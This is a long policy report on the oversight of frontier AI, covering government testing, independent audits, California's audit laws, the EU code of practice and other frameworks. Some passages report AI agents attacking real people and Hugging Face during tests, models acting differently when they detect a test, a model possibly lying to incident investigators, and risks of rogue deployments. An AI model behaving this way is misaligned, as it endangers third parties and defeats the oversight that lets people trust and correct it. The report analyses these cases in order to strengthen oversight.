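Companies can refuse to submit their models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI can still study a model after release, but it is then too late to delay the launch to prevent harm. Even so, AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

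The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in an August letter to the commerce secretary that the center had no permanent head and had lost one after four days.

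Since June 2026, the United States has also been building a classified testing system under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing models.

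Secrecy can stop attackers from learning which weaknesses the government knows about, but it makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It suggests using federally funded research centers that already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This seems a sensible compromise, since it would add a second opinion without making the tests public. The government has less reason to hide the general rules for companies, but as of September it had not released the voluntary framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

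The two governments publish some of their results. In spring 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations from start to finish, the second model to do so. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly judged that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. AISI also reported that month that two other recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

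If the gap between closed and downloadable models stays the same, keeping a closed model off the market may give hospitals and banks only a few months to fix their software before anyone can download a similar model. That time could still be useful if defenders get early access to the closed model.

Testing for dangerous abilities can cause harm. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, AI agents with internet access acted against real people who were not involved in the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It could resume most of its testing by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that requires more testing should also set aside money to make the tests secure.

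### When models recognize a test

Models now often recognize that someone is testing them. Anthropic's researchers examined signs of this inside its models during automated checks of their behavior. They judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema, who writes on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

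A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then cause harm in ordinary use. This problem is greatest in tests of how a model tends to behave. In tests of what a model can do, detection matters mainly if the model deliberately underperforms. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the model's behavior when it does and doesn't seem to detect a test. A pass is more trustworthy if they find no difference.

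When AISI researchers recreated the July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for believing so, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The targets in the original incident were real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may also be dangerous outside the laboratory, so developers should not excuse bad behavior on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real.

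### What a policymaker may conclude

A model "passes" a capability evaluation if it stays below the level that would trigger action, so a low score is the reassuring one.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation: pass | These testers could not get the model to do the task with the tools and time they had | Whether better prompts, more computing power or new tools would change the result |
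| Capability evaluation: fail | The model can do the task in test conditions, so the developer should take the action it planned | Whether the safeguards would stop misuse, and whether the ability works outside the test |
| Red-teaming: pass | Defeating the safeguards takes more effort than these attackers made | Whether more skilled or persistent attackers would succeed |
| Red-teaming: fail | The safeguards can fail, and the developer should fix them or add other protection | How many people would find the same weakness |
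| Human trial: no significant difference | The trial did not show that the model helps; the confidence interval shows how large a benefit remains possible | Whether newer models or more skilled users would do better |
| Human trial: clear improvement | The model helps people like the participants with tasks like those in the trial | Whether they could complete every other step needed to cause harm |

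A failure can be a false alarm if the test was unrealistic or the model cheated, so the developer should have a chance to explain it. But if the harm would be severe and irreversible, it makes sense to keep the extra safeguards in place while the testers investigate.

A government can learn more from several passed tests than from one, especially if different teams used different methods and someone independent of the developer checked the work. It could then reasonably allow a wider release while still requiring the developer to monitor use and report incidents.

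## Independent audits

Developers run most safety tests themselves, so a government needs a way to find out whether a company ran the tests it described and acted on the results. While a test measures how a model behaves, an audit checks a company's claims, procedures and records against a stated criterion, such as a law or the company's own safety framework.

Suppose a developer has promised to release a model with strong hacking abilities only if red-teamers spend 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and fail. An auditor would ask for the red-teamers' time records and check that they attacked the released version, not an earlier one. She would also find out who approved the release and whether anyone shortened the 200 hours after seeing the first results. She might repeat a few of the tests, but the company could pass all of them and still fail the audit because it had skipped a step.

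California has a particular need for audits because SB 53 makes large developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside checks, the state may enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. This seems right, since officials can't punish violations they never hear about, and they can't count on a whistleblower to report every one. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required independent audits, and so would an earlier version of SB 53, starting in 2030. Legislators removed the clause from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly analysis.

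### Who counts as independent

A developer can evaluate its own model (first-party assessment) or hire a contractor to do it (second-party assessment). Bommasani and colleagues argued in the California report that society also needs third-party assessment, by people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

Supporters of independent audits argue that thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in AI models, far more than any company employs to do so. These people also come from more countries, professions and backgrounds than a developer's staff, so they notice different problems, and they have less reason to play down what they find.

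The first two advantages belong to a crowd of volunteers using a public product. They may discover that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language nobody at the company speaks, but they can't discover that managers ignored a warning before the launch. An auditor with access to confidential records might, but she would normally need a contract with the company and would often charge it a fee. Many "independent" audits are therefore closer to second-party assessments under the California group's strict definition. A government that wants both kinds of scrutiny has to protect the volunteers and regulate the auditors.

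### A safe harbor for researchers

AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so someone who shows that a model's safeguards don't work could lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues compared this protection to what outside cybersecurity testers receive.

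Good faith is hard to judge, because a criminal who gets caught may also claim to be a researcher. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would protect only researchers who follow established best practices, and they warn against creating a "liability gap". A legislature could, for example, require researchers to leave other people's data alone and to warn the developer before publishing. It could also keep them liable if a careless test damages somebody's computers.

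A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so the California group also wanted a system for passing findings to every company that might need to act. The same system could handle incident reports. Neither of the audit laws California adopted in September 2026 creates a safe harbor, so volunteers depend on each company's goodwill.

### Scope, criterion and access

Designing an audit starts with choosing its scope. An audit of one model can miss problems elsewhere in the company, such as poor security around the computers that store the weights, or a more capable model that staff already use internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole organization for risks including deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Because this is a lot for one team, they accept that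 a single audit may cover only part of it, as long as others cover the rest.

The auditor also needs a criterion. She can check whether the company told the truth, followed its own policies, obeyed the law, or matched the best practices in the industry. These criteria can produce very different verdicts. A company with a weak safety framework could follow it perfectly and pass an audit against it, but a comparison with better companies would expose the weakness. Good criteria depend on technical standards, many of which are still immature.

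Access determines how much an auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At level 1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess particular systems.
- At level 2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the company.
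- At level 3, auditors would take still less for granted, but the necessary methods do not yet exist.
- At level 4, also not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. Auditors might examine a model's internals, records of its training, minutes of safety decisions and figures on how the company divides its computing power, and they might interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

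These levels are useful because a customer learns very little from the word "audited" alone. But even the best audits now available can't rule out that a company is hiding something important, and lawmakers would be making a mistake if they treated them as proof of safety.

Audit findings, like test results, go out of date when a company changes its model or safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine occasional deep reviews with new checks after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

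### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for her next contract has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant chose and paid the private auditor who measured its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

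About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. These visits were the "back-checks".
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

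Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. The new system also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings.

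AI companies and their auditors have the same conflict of interest, but some of the remedies would be hard to copy. Random assignment works only if there are many competent auditors to choose from, and few organizations can assess a frontier model. Back-checks require a measurement that a second team can repeat. A technician can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but an AI company may have changed its model by then, so it would have to keep the old version and its records. Whether its safeguards are "adequate" also can't be measured with a single number.

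The regulator's cooperation probably mattered too. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, Gujarat's pollution board took part from the start and approved the changes the researchers tested. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the main results don't show how much each one contributed.

Central payment is the easiest part to transfer. California could charge large developers a fee, put the money in a fund and have a state agency hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. They also call for disclosure of financial ties and for terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Random assignment is impractical for now because there are too few auditors, but a third party could still pay them.

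### What happens to the findings

Companies won't give auditors full access if every detail is published. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's directors and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a summary or redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Even the short version should include the audit's scope, level of assurance and reasoning, because readers who see only the verdict can't tell whether the auditor inspected the company or merely endorsed it.

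A government also has to decide what happens after a bad finding. It could give the company a deadline to fix the problem, require the auditor to tell the regulator, or stop the company from releasing the model until a second audit. The right response depends on how serious the problem is. A missing signature on a test record doesn't justify delaying a product, but evidence that the company faked the test does. If a bad finding has no consequences, the company can ignore the report or hire a different auditor the next year.

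### California's two audit laws

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state give a special designation to expert auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register and rules of conduct for auditors in general. Both laws apply to audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, such as a check on whether a developer follows its safety framework under SB 53. They probably would not cover a study of whether a model might misbehave if the study made no reference to California law.

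| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | Designation of expert auditors as independent verification organizations | A public register of AI auditors |
| What stays voluntary | Seeking the designation, and hiring a designated organization | Hiring an auditor, unless another law requires it |
| What it requires of auditors | Independence, expertise and a yearly report, for those with the designation | Registration before they offer, sell or conduct a covered audit, from 1 January 2029 |
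| State's deadline in the law | 1 January 2028 for the criteria and procedures | 1 January 2029 for the register |
| Deadline under Executive Order N-9-26 | 1 May 2027 | 1 December 2027 |

California's governor moved up only the state's own deadlines. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, so the register could be open for 13 months before anyone has to join it.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explicitly does not require any developer to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit. California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating these organizations, considering whether applicants can assess AI risks, employ qualified people, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the audited company's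 control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

A verification organization may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule doesn't address the problem in Gujarat, where plants could choose their auditors and an honest auditor might lose business. Each organization must report its methods and any relevant changes to its funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but it doesn't have to report what its audits found.

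Earlier versions of SB 813 gave companies a much stronger reason to take part. In one, a developer could have defended itself against a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. Legislators also dropped a proposed commission that, as the California Assembly described it, would have set both minimum and more advanced safety standards.

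Removing the liability protection was sensible while audits are immature, because a weak audit could have made it harder for victims to win compensation. But it left developers with less reason to hire a verification organization. Brundage and colleagues suggest other incentives, such as requiring audits of companies that sell AI to the government and clarifying whether insurance covers AI risks. California could require audits of companies that sell AI to the state without regulating the whole industry.

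AB 1405 says more about how auditors must behave. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, though a reasonable fee for the audit does not count
- evaluate its own work
- assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit
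- stop its employees from reporting violations, or punish them for doing so

The auditor must give the company a signed report with the results, suggested remedies where appropriate, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. Requiring auditors to list these gaps is one of the best parts of the law, since it makes it harder to present a brief look at some company documents as a full inspection. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

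Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor to the agency, which may investigate. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

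The rule on auditors changing jobs has a large gap. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after finishing. Restoring the waiting period would be a simple improvement, though it may deter some people from joining a small profession.

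AB 1405 also requires the auditor to give its report only to the company. The company doesn't have to publish it, and the auditor has no duty to tell the state about a violation. An audit could therefore find that a developer had broken SB 53, and the attorney general might not learn of it. In November 2026 the Governor of California released recommendations to make independent testing and verification mandatory, but legislators would still have to decide who sees the results.

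### Outside reviews of frontier developers

The most ambitious outside reviews so far have been voluntary. In February and March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

METR had unusually deep access to AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw "chains of thought", the text a model produces as it works through a problem. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to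 make them very hard to shut down.

METR's review was a risk assessment rather than an audit against a fixed criterion, but it shows what companies will agree to when no law compels them. The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on some previous arrangements. However, they could withdraw at any time before approving the use of their private information, and METR would not have told the public. They could also remove private facts from the report, and METR disclosed the removal only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions.

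METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer choosing between two developers, or an official deciding which one to inspect first, would want those comparisons. METR also receives free access and computing credits from companies it has assessed, and uses them for its wider research.

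A second review took place after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine what happened but limited the review mainly to events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported, and their groups published a 91-page analysis.

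The records covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, far too much for the three researchers to read, so they used one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to go through them. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the researchers could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the three, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so much on AI.

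OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate and publish at length. But the company under investigation chose the investigators, set the dates, and supplied the main tool and the credits to run it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself now wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. A sensible first step would be to let a public authority decide the scope of such an investigation. Investigators should also check a sample of the AI's work by hand, or repeat it with a model from a different company.

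### Objections

At a legislative hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, Citizen Portal reported. But financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules, while under AB 1405, AI auditors would have to follow industry standards only where suitable ones exist. Bennett's point is a good reason to write the standards quickly and avoid overstating what registration proves, but a weaker reason to have no register, since people would still sell AI audits and the public would know less about who they were.

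A shortage of good auditors is a more serious obstacle. If California required every large developer to undergo a deep audit next year, the few capable groups would be overwhelmed, and less competent firms would rush into the market. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at different levels and letting specialists form teams. (Several of them work for organizations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the field's growth.) A government could start with the largest developers and a narrow question, such as whether each one follows its own safety framework, and add harder questions as more auditors gain experience.

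Auditors may also reassure people who ought to be worried. In Gujarat the false reports were probably worse than no reports, because they gave officials a reason to leave polluting plants alone. SB 813 tries to limit this danger by requiring the state to say that it does not endorse any AI system, but few customers read disclaimers. Checking the auditors would do more. Brundage and colleagues want a body with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that oversees auditors of listed companies. Such a body could also carry out back-checks and watch for auditors who have grown too close to the companies that pay them.

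Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. The review of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. The same bill could ruin a nonprofit auditor or a small startup, which is another argument for paying auditors from a central fund and sparing small companies the deepest audits.

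Companies also worry that auditors will leak secrets or let hackers in. They already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to test their security, so the risk is manageable for most documents. Model weights are riskier to share because a company can't take them back after a theft. But auditors seldom need their own copy, and they can run most checks on the company's premises and machines. A developer that refuses even supervised access should have to explain why.

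## Technical standards and codes of practice

Auditors need rules specific enough to check. "Assess severe risks before release" is a sensible principle, but a company could claim to have followed it after a half-hour meeting, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. A checkable rule specifies what the company must do, what it must record, which result would stop the release, and who is responsible for the decision.

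### From a principle to a checkable rule

Suppose the principle applies to the invented developer that tests its model on ten practice hospital networks. A regulator could turn it into a rule like this:

| | Too vague to check | Checkable | What an inspector would look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Test the model thoroughly | Give outside testers at least 20 working days with the version that has the fewest safeguards | Contracts and access logs |
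| Record | Document the results | Send the regulator every score by release day, with five randomly chosen transcripts from each test | The date of the report, and a fresh sample of transcripts |
| Pass condition | Make sure the risk is acceptable | Release the model only if it takes over two networks or fewer | The scores, and whether anyone changed the limit after seeing them |
| Responsible person | Senior leaders are accountable | The chief risk officer, who does not run research or products, signs the decision | The signature and the officer's job description |

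Several of these details come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the two-network limit does not. That limit is the hardest part to write because nobody has shown that a model is safe if it takes over two practice networks and dangerous if it takes over three. Engineers can more easily agree on a reporting deadline. Still, a debatable number is more useful than the word "acceptable", because outsiders can criticize it and notice if the company changes it.

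Published standards differ in what they cover. A management standard describes how an organization should run itself. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit its own work. An outside firm can then certify the company, but the certificate is little evidence of how dangerous any particular model is.

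A test standard specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories get similar results from the same model. A performance limit sets the result a product must achieve, like California's 7.5-inch maximum for the height of a step. AI has several management standards, some immature test standards and hardly any performance limits, partly because requirements for a committee are much easier to write than tests that measure a danger, and because a limit is of little use until people trust the measurement.

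### How the EU wrote its code

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. In July 2024 the European Commission's AI Office invited interested groups to help write the code of practice. It chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied.

Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They divided into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and company governance. The chairs wrote the text. Participants could comment at online meetings or in writing, and model developers also had their own workshop in October.

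- 14 November 2024: The chairs publish a first draft and give participants two weeks to comment in writing.
- 19 December 2024: The second draft appears, with comments due by 15 January. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs explain that the short timeframe led them to focus mainly on clarifying the text and adding essential details.
- 11 March 2025: The third draft contains 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk.
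- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the final code. The chapter on safety and security now has ten commitments.

The drafters had planned to finish in May (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), but they finished 23 days before the legal duties took effect, which left companies little time to prepare.

The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, which measure how well a company keeps its commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that participants should not expect them in the final version either, and that the chairs strengthened the reporting commitments instead. As a result, the AI Office gets more information but has fewer fixed measures to judge it against.

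### What the safety chapter requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a signatory must:

1. Write a safety framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.
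3. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods. Qualified outside evaluators must also test it, unless it is no more dangerous than a model the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and could not find any.
4. Define measurable tiers for each of those four risks, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that this model has not reached. The company decides how to use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and must leave a safety margin.
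5. Add safeguards and repeat the assessment if a risk is not acceptable. The company may not go ahead until it is.
6. Send the AI Office a report by release day that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days over the full one.

The company must also divide responsibility for these risks among its board, executives and operational teams. It can meet this requirement by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. A company whose head of product also approves the risk assessment would have to justify that arrangement.

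After release, the company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. These duties go further than California's because they cover a serious breach of a hospital's computers even if nobody is hurt.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test responsibly, and not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, other than in exceptional cases. These promises give some outside researchers the protection that California's two audit laws left out, although companies set the criteria for who gets special access.

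The code is much more precise about computer security than about acceptable risk. It specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security for unreleased models and requires companies to plan for, at a minimum, outside attacks by roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. But it does not state how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and it leaves each company to set its own threshold for acceptable risk, which is the most important question. The drafters may have had little choice, because security engineers have agreed on good encryption for years, while nobody has an equivalent measure of acceptable catastrophic risk.

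### Who signed, and what a signature does

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the full code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed either.

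A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, which the European Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies have to prove compliance in their own way. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The code is still weaker than a formal European standard, which would give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. But the code has become the practical benchmark even for companies that reject it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

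### Enforcement by late 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the office had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had reached the internet during tests and attacked other organizations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office followed up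 in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, a spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

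A case could fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned this. The code's signatories promised to manage risks during development and to confine their models in isolated environments or use an equivalent protection. But the code is only a way of complying with the AI Act, so if the act does not cover an internal test that goes wrong, the European Commission cannot fine a company for breaking that promise.

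The AI Office may also have too few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who wrote the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100, with higher pay and faster recruitment for technical specialists. In November 2026, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rested on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. This is a serious weakness, because even detailed reports are of little use if the regulator can't find the errors in them.

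The drafters did get one thing they had recommended, a special channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office had opened it by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, took a looser approach in its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's own staff wrote the text, whereas the EU relied on outside experts. Congress ordered the framework in a law passed at the start of 2021. NIST asked the public for information that July, published a concept paper and two drafts, held workshops, and released the final version in January 2023. More than 240 organizations sent comments.

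The framework groups its advice under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which people will use a system and what might go wrong, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions about what to do about the risks. NIST divides these into 72 desired outcomes. One is that an organization has determined and documented how much risk it will tolerate, but NIST does not specify how much that should be. Organizations as different as a bank and a weapons laboratory could therefore use the framework, but either could choose a reckless level of risk and still satisfy it.

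In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with about 200 suggested actions for 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons.

The framework is voluntary, but several state laws refer to it:

- Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, gave a defense to companies that followed the framework, or an equivalent, and found and fixed their own violations.
- Texas protects a company that finds a violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile or another recognized framework.
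- Montana requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy that considers the framework or a comparable standard.

These laws give companies a good reason to use the framework, but courts must then decide whether a company "complied" with a document that NIST did not write as a set of requirements. A company with a dangerous product might have a strong defense if its paperwork is thorough. Legislators could avoid this by naming the outcomes that a company must achieve.

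A government agency's framework is also open to political pressure. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A state law that automatically adopts the framework's latest version would adopt such changes without a vote by legislators.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia appointed a temporary group of a dozen experts in February 2024 to advise on guardrails for high-risk AI. That September the government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which mainly addressed organizations that use AI rather than those that build frontier models. It asked them to:

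1. Set up and publish a process for accountability, including who is responsible and how the organization will obey the law.
2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data.
4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards.
5. Make sure people can control a system or intervene.
6. Tell users when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its output.
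7. Let people who are affected challenge the outcome.
8. Share information with other organizations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that would let outsiders assess compliance.
10. Consult the people with a stake in the system, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

On the same day, the government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI, a plan it later dropped. The first nine were nearly the same as the voluntary ones. The tenth would have required organizations to undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that they had met the other nine. The voluntary list is a useful reminder for managers, but an organization can claim to follow it without anyone checking.

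In October 2025 Australia's National AI Centre replaced the standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance has one version for beginners and another for specialists. The shorter list is probably more useful to a small business, but the standard had lasted only 13 months, and companies that had built their procedures around its ten guardrails had to adapt them.

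### Detail, speed and influence

Detailed rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner. The EU's drafters tried to avoid this by requiring "state-of-the-art" tests instead of naming particular ones. The requirement can then improve with the science, but companies and officials can disagree about which tests qualify. The code also defines "best practice" as what the developers of the most advanced models accept, so the standard would rise or fall with how cautious those developers are. A better arrangement might be to keep the general duties stable and put specific tests and limits in an annex that the AI Office updates every few months.

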